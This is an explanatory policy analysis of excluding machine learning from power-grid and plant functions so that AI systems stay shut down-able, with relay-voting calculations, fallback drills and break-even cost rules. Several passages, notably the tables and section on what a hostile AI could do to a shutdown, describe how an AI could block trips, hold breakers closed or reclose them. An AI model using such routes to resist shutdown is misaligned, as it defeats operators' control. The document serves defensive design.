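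A gauge stuck in this way at the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty filling controls* (2006) reports that a petrol tank's reading stopped changing at about 3 am, while a pipeline kept delivering 550 cubic metres an hour. By 5:20, when the tank should have been full, it had received about 1,280 cubic metres that the gauge did not register. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, the regulators' official account, records that it was inoperable. Petrol overflowed and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded at 6:01.

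No ML was involved, but a Simplex supervisor that relied on the same gauge would not have prevented the explosion. A check against a different measurement could have helped. A flow of 550 cubic metres an hour adds more than 90 cubic metres in 10 minutes, so a level reading that does not change is obviously wrong. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the depot's gauging system could raise an alarm when a level did not move as expected, but apparently nobody had set this up correctly for that tank. The inquiry later recommended independent and automatic overflow prevention.

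Shared computers create the same weakness as shared sensors. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that Simplex guarantees safety only if the backup and the decision module run correctly in every cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the guarantee. The University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* reduces this risk by running the supervisor in a secure environment, apart from the ordinary software. Both environments still run on one processor, so a hardware or power failure could stop them together. A supervisor limits the damage from a bad controller, but it is an AI-independent shutdown path only if it has its own sensors and hardware and runs software the AI cannot change.

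### Paying for the ability to revert

In all four designs, people or fixed logic must take over when the AI fails or officials order it turned off. The owner has to arrange the money, equipment and trained staff for this beforehand.

When a grid operator loses its AI models, part of the cost is extra reserve. If NESO lost its learned models for three days, it would need roughly as much extra reserve on those days as under a permanent ban. At the same yearly rate, three days of reserve would cost about £1 million to £1.2 million, compared with £125 million to £150 million for a full year. Even at ten times the usual price, occasional reversion would be far cheaper than a ban. But NESO would have to find the reserve at short notice, which it cannot count on when margins are tight. It would also need to keep running its older forecasts alongside the new ones to know how large the older forecasts'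 errors were and how much reserve to add.

The critical figure for a plant is how long staff need to reach stable manual control. Suppose the AI stops when the water tank is halfway through its 36 cubic metres of usable storage and inflow exceeds outflow by 20 litres a second. Staff have 15 minutes before the level reaches 4.60 metres. If they need 30, fixed logic has to control the tank in the meantime. Managers can only guess how long staff will need until they have timed a real crew.

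Drills with the AI switched off provide that measurement and keep operators' skills fresh. If each of five crews ran the plant without AI for one 12-hour shift twice a year, the AI would be off for 120 hours, or 1.4% of the year. The plant would lose about that share of the AI's annual savings, a small loss in exchange for a tested fallback. Because drills carry some risk, a plant would sensibly start on a simulator, then hold a drill on a quiet day with the AI ready to resume, and only later hold one at night or in bad weather.

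#### A 72-hour test without AI

Some writers on AI safety want organisations to show they can run for 72 hours without AI and keep errors within agreed limits. A plant would measure how long staff take to reach stable manual control (perhaps with a target of 30 minutes), how many errors they make, and what share have taken part in a drill. It would write down the conditions under which staff must switch the AI off, and name people on each shift who may do so without asking an AI team. When the AI was switched back on, it would only advise at first, while staff kept control. The proposal's example is an imagined exercise at a chemical plant, so there are no results yet from a real one.

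A three-day test spans several shift changes and can expose problems that a one-hour drill would miss, such as a report that only the AI produces. Its main benefit is finding faults that staff can then fix. Passing it is weak statistical evidence, because even ten passes in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of failure in any one test is below 26%.

The conditions of the test matter more than the exact number of hours. A utility that passes in mild weather has shown little about how it would cope in a heatwave. The Ukrainian distributors had to run parts of their networks by hand for months. A test at one company also doesn't show what would happen if every company reverted on the same day and needed the same reserve, contractors and spare parts.

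#### Falling back to a weaker AI

Another proposal is to replace a dangerous model with a weaker one that people trust more. If a developer had evidence that its newest model was helping attackers, it could switch customers who use the model for cyberdefence to an older version and tell them to add human monitoring. The change could take minutes, and customers would lose much less than if they had no AI. This approach would suit work that people can no longer practically do by hand.

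Simplex can make such a fallback safer. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup is safe. A weaker model could then serve as the backup, as long as the supervisor always kept a plan it had already checked, such as closing the tank's valve, to use if the weaker model did not produce a safe one.

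The objection to using a weaker AI as a backup is that it may fail along with the main one. An older model from the same developer may have learned the same mistakes from similar data, and it may run in the same data centre, in which case both models would stop if officials cut the power there. If an attacker or a hostile AI has taken over the developer's systems, neither model can be trusted. A small forecasting model on the grid operator's own computers avoids some of these problems and may be a good first substitute for a large commercial one. The operator would still need a forecast that uses no machine learning in case it had to switch off all its AI.

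## Designs that combine AI with fixed protection

A runtime supervisor can correct a bad command because a tank takes time to fill. Protection has a fraction of a second to make one yes-or-no decision, and no later command can undo a missed fault. Engineers who want to use a learned detector in protection therefore have to decide how much its vote counts beside those of fixed relays. There are four main arrangements:

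- The AI may add a trip. Its output contact sits in parallel with the relay's, so either can open the breaker.
- The AI may block a trip. The two contacts sit in series, so both must close before the breaker opens.
- Two of three devices must agree, and the AI is one of the three.
- The AI has no vote, but it selects which of several tested groups of settings the relays use.

### A worked example of voting

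This example uses invented error rates and assumes that the devices err independently. A fixed relay misses 2% of faults and trips falsely in 0.5% of disturbances. An ML detector misses 0.5% of faults but trips falsely in 2% of disturbances.

Let m be the probability of missing a fault and f the probability of a false trip, with R for the relay and AI for the detector. If either can trip:

missed = m_R × m_AI = 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.01%

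false = 1 − (1 − f_R)(1 − f_AI) = 1 − 0.995 × 0.98 = 2.49%

If both must agree, the formulas change places:

missed = 1 − (1 − m_R)(1 − m_AI) = 2.49%

false = f_R × f_AI = 0.01%

For two-of-three voting, engineers add a second relay identical to the first. The vote misses a fault if both relays miss it, or if the AI and exactly one relay miss it:

missed = m_R² + 2m_R(1 − m_R)m_AI = 0.06%

The same formula with f in place of m gives about 0.02% for false trips. Disturbances are far more common than faults, so the last column of the table assumes 100 disturbances for every fault.

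| Arrangement | Missed faults | False trips | In 100 faults and 10,000 disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relay, no AI | 2% | 0.5% | 2 missed, 50 false |
| Either relay or AI can trip | 0.01% | 2.49% | 0.01 missed, 249 false |
| Relay and AI must agree | 2.49% | 0.01% | 2.49 missed, 1 false |
| Two of three: two relays and AI | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.06 missed, 2 false |
| Two of three: three relays, no AI | 0.12% | 0.007% | 0.12 missed, 0.7 false |

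Letting the AI add trips catches almost two more faults but causes about 200 more false trips. That would be a bad tradeoff on an important transmission line, but it could be a good one on a rural feeder where a fallen conductor might start a fire.

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) makes a similar tradeoff in California with its Downed Conductor Detection, which opens lines for faults that ordinary relays may not detect. *ISM Status Update Report 8*, written by the independent monitor that follows PG&E's safety work for the California Public Utilities Commission, lists 217 such outages in 2025. After patrols and investigations, PG&E judged that 45 of them had probably prevented an ignition. Some of the other 172 may also have removed a danger, such as a live wire that would not have started a fire.

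Letting the AI block trips looks attractive in the table because it prevents 49 false trips and adds only about half a missed fault. Two-of-three voting produces fewer missed faults and fewer false trips than the single relay, but most of that improvement comes from having three devices. Using the AI as the third device instead of another fixed relay halves the missed faults but triples the false trips.

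### When devices make the same mistakes

Independent errors are unlikely in practice. A fault that is hard for a relay to detect, such as a branch leaning on a line, is often hard for a model too. Suppose the ML detector misses 20% of the faults that the relay misses, instead of 0.5%. If either can trip, together they miss 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4% of faults, 40 times the figure in the table.

Shared errors also make blocking less effective. If the AI would trip falsely in half of the disturbances that make the relay trip falsely, requiring both to agree leaves 0.25% false trips, instead of the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent. If the AI is wrong every time the relay is, blocking prevents no false trips.

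In the two-of-three vote, shared errors in the two identical relays are the bigger problem. If a common cause accounts for 10% of the relays' errors, the vote misses about 0.25% of faults and trips falsely in about 0.07% of disturbances, three to four times the figures in the table. If a technician loads the same wrong setting into both relays, their matching votes override the AI's.

Engineers can reduce this overlap by giving the AI different information. Hu and colleagues question whether a model that uses the same features as a relay would recognise faults any better. They see more promise in high-frequency signals, which simple circuit models cannot relate to a fault's location or severity. If engineers train the model on old recordings labelled according to what the relays did, it learns to repeat the relays' mistakes.

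Measuring the overlap would take years. Hu and colleagues cite about 2,000 faults a year on 620,000 kilometres of high-voltage line in China, or one for every 310 kilometres. A utility with 31,000 kilometres of similar line would record about 100 faults a year. If its relays missed 2% of them, the utility would need 15 years to collect 30 missed faults to test the AI on.

Hu and colleagues describe a commercial secondary-arc detector that uses a small neural network to help decide when to reclose a line, but not when to trip it. The detector weights and combines the results of one algorithm that examines harmonics, another that examines the voltage angle, and the neural network, which examines the shape of the voltage wave. In one recorded case, detecting the end of the arc could have shortened the wait before reclosing from 1.2 to 0.5 seconds. The other algorithms limit the harm if the neural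 network misses an arc. But all three examine the voltage on the disconnected phase, so a faulty voltage sensor could cause errors in all of them at once.

### Letting AI choose among tested settings

When an AI selects a relay's settings, it chooses among groups that engineers have tested beforehand. The relay applies the selected group with fixed logic, so the AI never decides whether a particular event is a fault. But the AI can still select a group that is useless in the current state of the grid, even if that group is safe in another state.

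On the feeder whose relay trips at 600 A and whose solar farm can supply at most 280 A to a fault, engineers might store a second group of settings that trips at 200 A, for when the feeder runs on its own. If the AI selected that group while the feeder was connected to the grid and carrying 300 A, the relay would disconnect healthy customers. If it selected the 600 A group while the feeder was running on its own, the relay would not trip for any fault fed by the solar farm.

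Engineers therefore have to test each group in every state where the AI could select it, or add fixed logic that rejects a dangerous choice. On this feeder, the position of one breaker shows which group is right, so AI is unnecessary. ML is more useful when the best choice depends on many measurements and every available choice keeps the line protected.

#### Fast-trip settings in California

PG&E's fast-trip settings nearly meet that condition. Without them, relays still clear ordinary short circuits, but more slowly. The CPUC reports that PG&E can use the faster settings on 46,000 miles of distribution line serving about 2 million customers. PG&E decides once a day where fire risk justifies them, and each decision normally lasts 24 hours.

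Machine learning helps assess the risk. PG&E's *Predicting Risk, Preventing Impact* (2026) describes a Fire Potential Index that uses learned models to forecast, hour by hour, the probability of large and catastrophic fires in cells of 0.7 square kilometres. PG&E trained it on more than 30 years of weather and fuel data and on satellite records of fires. In 2022 PG&E said that its meteorology and operations teams assessed the risk each day before enabling the settings, so the forecast did not control the relays directly.

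According to the CPUC, PG&E calculates that its fast-trip measures cut ignitions by 69% in higher-risk conditions compared with 2018 to 2020, after adjusting for weather. That figure does not separate the ML model's contribution from the effect of fast tripping itself. A simpler fire-weather index might select many of the same days. PG&E's *2025 WMP Annual Implementation Report* puts the average outage under the fast-trip settings at 137 minutes in 2025.

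In a 2026 pilot on 10 circuits covering 930 miles, PG&E removes the remaining deliberate delay when the index reaches one of its highest levels and other fire conditions are met. Faults then clear in about four cycles instead of nine.

Version B of the rule would allow this use of ML if a person enabled the settings. Version C would allow it if engineers had shown, without using ML, that every settings group the model could select protects the line adequately.

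#### Changing the voting rule under stress

ML can also set how many fixed relays must agree before a breaker opens. In calm conditions, any one of three relays can open it. When the grid is under stress and a false trip could start a cascade, two of the three must agree. The Virginia Tech dissertation *Methodology for a Security-Dependability Adaptive Protection Scheme based on Data Mining* used decision trees to classify the state of the grid from synchronised measurements and predict the best balance between missed and false trips.

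If each relay has the error rates in the worked example, letting any of the three trip gives 0.0008% missed faults and 1.49% false trips. Two-of-three voting gives 0.12% missed faults and 0.007% false trips. Even if a model always selected the wrong rule, the missed-fault rate would be at most 0.12%, still far below the 2% of a single relay, and the false-trip rate would be at most 1.49%.

This approach has been tested in the field but is apparently not in routine use. *Application of Advanced Wide Area Early Warning Systems with Adaptive Protection* summarises a project by three universities, PG&E and Southern California Edison, funded by the US Energy Department. The team field-tested a method that detects stress and sends a signal to change how relays respond in real time.

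Later versions remain research proposals. Samantaray and Panigrahi (2018) used a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to bias transmission protection against unnecessary trips when the grid is under stress. *Synchro phasors assisted back up protection of transmission line* (2018) used a single decision tree and tested it on a standard 39-bus model grid. Oelhaf and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for adaptive protection as still exploratory.

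#### Preparing the settings

Software can also help engineers prepare settings, as it did after a partial blackout in Colombia in which the relay on a short 115-kilovolt line failed to trip. Hu and colleagues report that a program proposed new settings by combining hand-written rules with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the best candidates found so far. These settings scored 50.2% on the program's own performance measure, compared with 27.8% for conventional settings.

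Engineers reviewing the proposal found that the fastest zone would still respond to some faults beyond the end of the line, so they adopted the settings with a 100-millisecond delay on that zone. Hu and colleagues class the program as AI, but it searches with a simulator and does not learn from past data, so a ban limited to ML would probably not cover it.

### What a hostile AI could do to a shutdown

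Average error rates are of little use for judging an AI that is hostile or badly wrong, because its errors may come exactly when they do the most harm. The next table covers the same relays in the case where the AI always gives the worst possible answer.

| Arrangement | Missed faults if the AI always opposes a trip | False trips if the AI always favours a trip |
|---|---|---|
| Either relay or AI can trip | 2% | Breaker opens at once |
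| Relay and AI must agree | 100% | 0.5% |
| Two of three: two relays and AI | 3.96% | 1.00% |
| AI selects the voting rule for three relays | 0.12% | 1.49% |

An AI that can only add trips can cause an outage at any time, but it cannot prevent a shutdown, because the relay still works without it. That guarantee holds only if the AI has no other access to the equipment. If it could change the relay's settings, drain a shared battery or reclose the breaker, it could prevent or reverse a shutdown.

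If an AI can block a protection function from tripping, that function is no longer independent of the AI. Engineers could treat a lost signal from the AI as permission to trip. This would keep the protection working if the AI goes offline, but a hostile AI could still prevent a trip by continuing to send the block signal.

They could also limit how long a block may last, but even a short delay is dangerous in primary protection. If a fault stopped all output from the generator in the earlier stability example for 0.26 seconds instead of 0.06, the rotor would move ahead by about 91 degrees instead of 5.

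Letting AI block a trip is easier to justify on a backup zone, which already waits about a second before tripping. In 2003, a backup zone on the Sammis-Star line mistook heavy load for a fault and tripped the line. A correct block would have been valuable there, and the primary zone could have stayed free of AI. But backup protection exists for cases in which the primary protection has failed, and in those cases a hostile AI could still keep the breaker closed.

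In a two-of-three vote between two relays and an AI, the AI cannot block a trip when both relays detect the fault. But if the AI always votes no, a trip requires both relays to detect the fault, so the vote misses 1 − 0.98² = 3.96% of faults, compared with 2% for a single relay without AI.

Once one relay has failed, the AI's vote can decide the outcome. If the failed relay never votes to trip, the other relay and the AI must both do so, which means the AI can block the shutdown. If the failed relay is stuck voting to trip, the AI can open the breaker alone. Taking a relay out of service for maintenance has the same effect. Engineers can avoid this with fixed logic that removes the AI's vote whenever a relay is unavailable and lets the remaining relay trip by itself. When a relay fails, this logic works only if the relay's self-monitoring detects the failure.

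A regulator who mainly wanted to preserve the ability to shut equipment down could exempt added trips from versions B and C, but would then have to limit the outages those trips could cause.

### Limits on trips that AI adds

Suppose a utility lets an ML detector open 500 feeders, each supplying 5 MW. If a bad software update opened them all at once, the grid would lose 2,500 MW of demand. In a grid with 200 gigawatt-seconds of rotating energy, frequency would start to rise at about 0.38 hertz per second.

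The utility needs a limit on AI trips across the whole group, such as three feeders in any 10 minutes, which would hold the loss to 15 MW. Limiting each feeder to one AI trip a day would not help, because all 500 could trip in the same second. Each AI trip would need permission from a simple counter outside the AI's control. If the counter failed or a communication link broke, the AI could no longer trip feeders, but the fixed relays would keep working as before.

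A group limit reduces protection in storms, when many conductors may fall within minutes. After the third trip, the AI could only send alarms for faults that the relays did not detect. A utility could raise the limit during a storm, but a person should make that change, because the limit would not constrain an AI that could raise it.

Which breaker the AI trips matters as much as how many trips it adds. Reno and Blakely, in *AI-Based Protective Relays for Electric Grid Resiliency*, argue that AI in protection must be guaranteed to move the grid towards a more stable state in events it has never encountered. An added trip cannot meet that standard everywhere, because opening a healthy transmission line when the grid is under stress makes the grid less stable. An added trip can also cut power to pumps that another plant needs to shut down safely. Restricting the AI to small branches of the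 distribution network avoids most of this danger.

PG&E has reduced the effect of its fast trips by adding 507 sectionalising devices from 2023 to 2025, which divide lines into shorter sections. It is also trying to restore power sooner. Crews normally patrol a line before they switch it back on, but in a 2025 pilot they could skip the patrol if the fire risk had fallen, based on updated weather data. CPUC records 11 successful uses. Two of those outages ended in under five minutes, and the other nine averaged about 21 minutes.

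A deliberate delay can also prevent unnecessary trips. Waiting half a second would let nearby fuses act first, as the delay in an overcurrent relay does, and let the detector check whether the signal persists. But it would let a real fault burn longer. Of 20 ignitions that CPUC lists for PG&E's high-risk areas in extreme fire conditions from 2022 to 2025, 11 involved protective devices with delays above 60 milliseconds. A half-second delay might be acceptable in a wet region but not on a dry hillside in September.

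### Why a manual trip must bypass the vote

In an AI emergency, people may want to disconnect equipment that has no electrical fault. A data centre's supply line, for example, would have normal current and voltage, so every relay would correctly vote against a trip. If the operator's command counted as one vote in three, the relays would outvote it.

The hand switch should connect to the breaker's trip coil after the voting logic, so that neither the AI nor a failed relay can block its signal. Many high-voltage breakers have two trip coils, and the switch can energise both from separate batteries.

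The breaker also has to stay open. Otherwise, automatic reclosing could restore the supply within a second, or an AI with access to the control system could close the breaker later. A lockout relay prevents both by interrupting the closing circuit until somebody resets the relay by hand at the site.

Technicians can test the arrangement during planned maintenance by forcing the voting logic to block a trip and then operating the switch. The breaker should open, and a close command from the control room should have no effect.

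## Comparing costs and benefits function by function

Wiring a hand switch to bypass the voting logic costs little and makes a shutdown much more likely to work. Banning learned solar forecasts could cost Britain tens of millions of pounds a year and would barely change that likelihood. A rule that treats all machine learning alike doesn't account for this difference, so anyone judging a proposed ban needs to consider each function separately.

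### A procedure for judging an exclusion

The assessment has five steps:

1. Name the function. "AI in the control room" is too vague. A usable description states what the model reads, what its output changes, and how long people have to catch a mistake.
2. Find the best substitute that uses no machine learning. This is the best tool engineers could have running when the rule takes effect, which may be better than the one the model replaced.
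3. Estimate the reliability lost with that substitute and put a yearly cost on it, including any extra reserve or equipment.
4. Estimate how much exclusion improves the chance that a shutdown works.
5. Compare the ban with the best hybrid, meaning the design that keeps most of AI's benefit and still leaves a shutdown path that works without it.

Nobody has data on failed AI shutdowns, so the estimate of the improvement in step 4 is mostly guesswork. Breaking the failure into separate events makes the guess easier to check. Suppose officials switch off every large AI system and NESO loses its learned forecasts. Losing the forecasts makes the shutdown fail only if NESO has no working substitute and the resulting shortage forces officials to switch the AI back on. If there is a 5% chance that NESO has no substitute, and in that case a 2% chance that officials switch the AI back on, banning the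 forecasts raises the chance of a successful shutdown by 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point.

The comparison is very different for a trip circuit. In the earlier example of an intruder, separating the shutdown system from the controller's network cut the chance of losing both systems from 45% to 0.5%.

The estimate should also include the effect on officials. Gruetzemacher argues that they are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable. Banning AI from a function can therefore have a benefit even if AI has no way to block a shutdown through it, but a tested fallback would reassure officials in much the same way.

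### The break-even rule

Regulators often must weigh a cost they can estimate against a benefit they can't. For such cases, Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends break-even analysis, which means calculating how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost, then judging whether it could plausibly be that large. For example, the US Department of Transportation expected a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars to cost $546 million to $620 million, but could put a price on only $265 million to $396 million of benefits. The department went ahead partly because some of the deaths the cameras would prevent were of small children run over by their own parents, and the standard value of a life leaves out the parents' anguish. The break-even question is whether sparing parents that anguish, together with the other unpriced benefits, was worth the difference.

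For AI in infrastructure, the least certain number is how often people will need to shut AI down. Exclusion pays when

p > C / (qL)

where p is the probability, in a given year, that people need to shut AI down, C is the yearly cost of exclusion, L is the loss if the shutdown fails, and q is the amount by which exclusion lowers the chance of failure.

In this example, C is £30 million, the developer's estimate of the yearly British solar saving, and L is an illustrative £500 billion. If q is 0.5, the threshold is £30 million ÷ £250 billion, or 0.012% a year. If q is 0.001, the threshold is 6% a year. Keeping AI out can therefore be worth the same cost for a trip circuit but not for a forecast.

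The comparison with a hybrid uses the same formula, applied to the extra cost and benefit of going from the hybrid to a full ban. The hybrid figures below are invented. The forecasting hybrid keeps the learned model and runs a conventional forecast beside it. In the trip-circuit hybrid, a learned model has a vote, but a hand switch bypasses it.

| Choice | Yearly cost | Fall in the chance of failure | Break-even probability per year |
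|---|---|---|---|
| Trip circuit: ban instead of no safeguard | £30 million | 0.5 | 0.012% |
| Trip circuit: hybrid instead of no safeguard | £5 million | 0.45 | 0.002% |
| Trip circuit: ban instead of hybrid | £25 million | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| Forecast: ban instead of no safeguard | £30 million | 0.001 | 6% |
| Forecast: hybrid instead of no safeguard | £3 million | 0.0008 | 0.75% |
| Forecast: ban instead of hybrid | £27 million | 0.0002 | 27% |

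A good hybrid makes a ban harder to justify in both cases. Someone who estimated the yearly probability at 1% would still ban ML from the trip circuit, but would keep the learned forecast and also pay for the conventional one.

The values of p and L must describe the same emergency. Small shutdowns, like that of Anthropic's two models in June 2026, may be fairly common, but a failure to stop those models would probably not have cost £500 billion. Combining the frequency of small shutdowns with the loss from a catastrophe would greatly overstate the case for exclusion.

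The benefit of excluding AI from one function can also depend on whether it is excluded from others. Suppose a shutdown must get past two AI systems, and each independently has a 50% chance of blocking it. The shutdown then works 25% of the time. Removing one system raises that to 50%, and removing both raises it to 100%. An assessor who looked at each system alone would count two gains of 25 percentage points, or 50 in total, when removing both gains 75. Systems that could block the same shutdown therefore need to be assessed together as well as separately.

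### Pricing an outage

To include lost reliability in C, an assessor needs a price for outages, usually the value of lost load. Researchers estimate it by asking customers how much they would pay to avoid an outage, or accept as compensation for one, and dividing the answer by the electricity the customers would have used during the outage.

Ofgem's *ED3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2026) values unsupplied electricity at £24,040 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in the scheme that rewards or penalises Britain's local network companies according to their customers' interruptions. At that rate, an hour without power costs about £7.40 for a household that uses 2.7 MWh a year, and a two-hour outage costs about £240,000 for a feeder supplying 5 MW.

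We can use this price to weigh missed faults against false trips. In the voting example, letting a learned detector add trips caught about two more faults and caused about 200 more false trips. If each false trip cut off a 5 MW feeder for two hours, the outages would cost about £48 million, or £24 million for each extra fault caught. That could be worth paying where a fallen line might start a deadly wildfire, but hardly anywhere else.

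Ofgem's price for lost load also limits what an operator should spend on replacing a forecast. At that price, £30 million is equivalent to about 1,250 MWh of lost load, or 1 GW of demand cut off for an hour and a quarter. If £30 million of extra reserve would prevent less lost load than that in an average year, accepting the outages would be cheaper on this measure.

The £24,040 figure is less exact than it looks. NERA, the consultancy whose study supports it, found that customers care more about losing power in winter than in summer. But they also use more electricity in winter, so the value per MWh is lower. An assessor who used seasonal values per MWh without accounting for seasonal demand could easily underestimate the harm from a winter outage. Ofgem also uses a different value for the transmission grid, where interruptions depend less on the season. The figure is therefore better suited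 to a failed local feeder than to a national shortage caused by a bad forecast.

### Long blackouts and deaths

British values of lost load have traditionally come from questions about short interruptions. Economic Insight's *Methodology for Estimating the Costs of Long-Duration Supply Interruptions* (2025) points out that the older study behind them described outages of no more than four hours. People asked about a four-hour outage have little reason to think about spoiled food, hotel bills or closed pharmacies.

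The consultancy adds prices for these and other costs. In its example, a highly vulnerable household with an electric car loses power for five days. The estimated harm is about £835 using the standard value and £2,304 using the fuller method. The higher figure is probably towards the top of the plausible range, because a network company commissioned the method to plan its storm spending and the method assumes the harm of a peak winter day throughout.

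Australia limits the price instead. In the Australian Energy Regulator's *Value of Network Resilience 2024*, the value for households is twice the standard value from 12 to 24 hours into an outage and 1.5 times after that, until the total reaches A$3,500. The regulator based this cap on the cost of a household generator, reasoning that people would buy one before they would pay more for a stronger network. The value for businesses has no cap but falls to half the standard rate after three days. The regulator says it had to use judgement in choosing these multiples. The cap makes sense for a storm in one district but is a poor guide to a national blackout, when everyone would want a generator and fuel at once.

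The standard price also leaves out most deaths. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared deaths after the blackout with the number expected from earlier years. It estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a 95% interval of 28 to 300. Officials had confirmed seven deaths. Women aged 85 and over accounted for most of the increase, and Portugal had no clear increase.

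An earlier estimate from Spain's mortality monitoring system was similar. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports 147 excess deaths, but the interval ran from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more.

At the $9 million per life that American regulators used in 2014, 167 deaths would add $1.5 billion to the cost of the blackout. That may be too high, because Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess deaths over the full week. Some very frail people may have died only a few days early. But the blackout lasted about ten hours in mild weather, and a longer one in winter could be far deadlier.

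At Ofgem's figure, the illustrative L of £500 billion equals the cost of a total blackout of Britain lasting about a month. At $9 million per life, it equals the cost of about 70,000 deaths. An AI that people could not shut down might do much less or enormously more harm than that.

### Can anyone estimate the probability?

The most obvious objection to the break-even rule is that nobody knows p. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such estimates are speculation presented as measurement. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that little empirical evidence supports them and recommends that analysts also describe uncertainty in ways that don't require a single probability.

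Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, replies that policymakers can't avoid judging the risk, at least implicitly. A regulator who allows AI in a trip circuit is acting as if the danger were small, even if no one writes down a number. A general call for precaution doesn't settle the question either, because keeping AI out of the grid might prevent one disaster but make a blackout more likely.

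Under the break-even rule, experts can disagree widely about p and still reach mostly the same decisions. Suppose their estimates of the yearly probability range from 0.2% to 5%. On the figures in the table, all of them should ban ML from the trip circuit, even when the alternative is the hybrid, and none should ban the learned forecast. They would disagree only about whether to pay for a conventional forecast as a backup, which is worthwhile if p is above 0.75%.

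An assessor can also rank functions without p or L by dividing C by q. Excluding ML from the trip circuit costs £600,000 a year for each percentage point of improvement in the chance of shutdown, compared with £300 million for excluding it from the forecast. A society that wants a more reliable shutdown should therefore start with the trip circuit, whatever the danger from AI. This ranking still depends on q, so using drills and intrusion tests to estimate q better would help more than another expert survey on the chance of catastrophe.

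A very large L causes a different problem, because it makes almost any exclusion look worthwhile. Phillips-Robins cites an estimate that human extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. Using that figure for L lowers the threshold for banning the forecast from 6% to about 0.0065% a year. Phillips-Robins warns against relying on numbers alone when a tiny probability of an enormous loss dominates the result, and asks policymakers to make a plausible case in words as well. That case is easy to make for a trip circuit, because an AI that can hold a breaker closed can prevent a shutdown. For a solar forecast, the case depends on a much longer chain of events, which a conventional backup would interrupt.

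### Ordinary outages also kill

Opponents of a ban can reply that outages kill people every year, while deaths from an AI that nobody can shut down are hypothetical. We can test this objection by stating the break-even rule in lives. Suppose a ban caused one more blackout like Spain's every 50 years, with 167 deaths each time, or about 3.3 a year, and that a failed AI shutdown would kill a million people. The ban would then save lives on average if the yearly probability of needing a shutdown exceeded 0.0007% with q at 0.5, or 0.33% with q at 0.001.

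The objection is therefore strong against bans that do little for shutdown, but weak against a ban in a trip circuit. It also depends on the ban causing more blackouts. Outages certainly kill people, but it is much less certain that excluding ML would cause more of them, because little protection uses ML today and extra reserve can usually compensate for a worse forecast.

### How dependence grows

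Supporters of a broad ban can reasonably object that any assessment based on today's conditions misses how dependence on AI can grow. A solar forecast may be harmless now because staff can still do without it. As they retire and the company stops maintaining its older tools, the forecast becomes harder to give up. Gruetzemacher counts such gradual overdependence as a way to lose control of AI by accident, in which people lose skills or control of infrastructure, or can't agree to switch the systems off.

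Suppose q for the forecast starts at 0.001 and doubles every two years, which can happen even if the forecast itself doesn't change. After ten years q is 0.032, and the threshold for a ban has fallen from 6% to about 0.19% a year.

The cost of giving up AI also grows. pv magazine reports the developer's estimate that its solar tool could save £150 million a year by 2035 if Britain meets its solar targets. At that cost, the threshold after ten years would be about 0.94%. Supporters of a ban could argue that it should therefore come early, before the savings become too large to give up.

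But the argument supports an early fallback requirement at least as well. Regular drills with a conventional forecast can stop q from growing while the operator still uses the better tool. A regulator could repeat the assessment every two years or so and add restrictions if drills showed that staff were taking longer to revert. However, drills are easy to cancel when budgets are tight, whereas a ban doesn't depend on staff running them every year. A regulator that doubts it can enforce drills therefore has a stronger reason to choose a ban.

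### Untracked tools and delayed renewables

A ban may also make shutdown harder by pushing engineers towards unauthorised tools. An engineer barred from using the company's learned forecast can still look at another one on a phone. That forecast would influence decisions without any testing, record or rehearsed substitute, so the company might be less prepared for a shutdown than before, which would make q negative in the formula. The risk is greatest under version A, which bars tools that are useful every day and easy to find elsewhere. It is much smaller for trip circuits, because connecting an unauthorised model to a breaker is far harder than looking up a forecast.

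Version A could also slow the growth of wind and solar power. With worse forecasts, each new solar farm adds more to the reserve an operator must hold. If the operator has to cut solar output to make room for gas plants that provide this reserve, the extra fuel and pollution belong in C. No one appears to have published measurements of either problem in a grid that has banned ML, so an assessor should treat both as reasons for caution about version A, without assigning them a precise cost.

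### Functions compared

The table applies the procedure to the main functions. "Measured" means the result comes from equipment in service or from forecasts checked against what happened. "Simulated" means it comes from a simulator, a replayed fault or a model run on past data. "Argued" means it rests on reasoning alone. The rows run roughly from the functions where keeping AI out helps a shutdown least to those where it helps most, and this order also rests on reasoning alone.

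| Function | Lost under version A | Lost under version B | Lost under version C | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a fault after a trip | About 600 metres more line to search in one case (simulated) | Nothing (argued) | Nothing (argued) | Fixed relay trips, model guides the crew (simulated) |
| Forecasting solar output and setting reserve | Larger solar errors (measured); roughly 400 to 480 MW more reserve (simulated) | Almost nothing (argued) | Almost nothing (argued) | Learned forecast with a conventional one running beside it (argued) |
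| Screening for instability | Faster screening of possible failures (simulated) | Nothing (argued) | Nothing in ordinary dispatch (argued) | Model selects cases, full simulation checks them (argued) |
| Running a process plant | A 40% steam saving on one task at Yokkaichi (measured) | The same saving (measured) | Nothing (measured) | Learned controller with separate shutdown equipment (measured) |
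| Controlling a solar inverter | Slightly faster voltage control (simulated) | The same (simulated) | Nothing (argued) | Learned controller under a runtime supervisor (simulated) |
| Choosing relay settings offline | A design aid (argued) | Nothing if a person loads the settings (argued) | Nothing if engineers verify them without ML (argued) | Model proposes, fault-study software checks (argued) |
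| Emergency load shedding | Fewer customers cut off in some emergencies (simulated) | The same (simulated) | The same (simulated) | Fixed relays, with settings that a model helped to tune and engineers verified (argued) |
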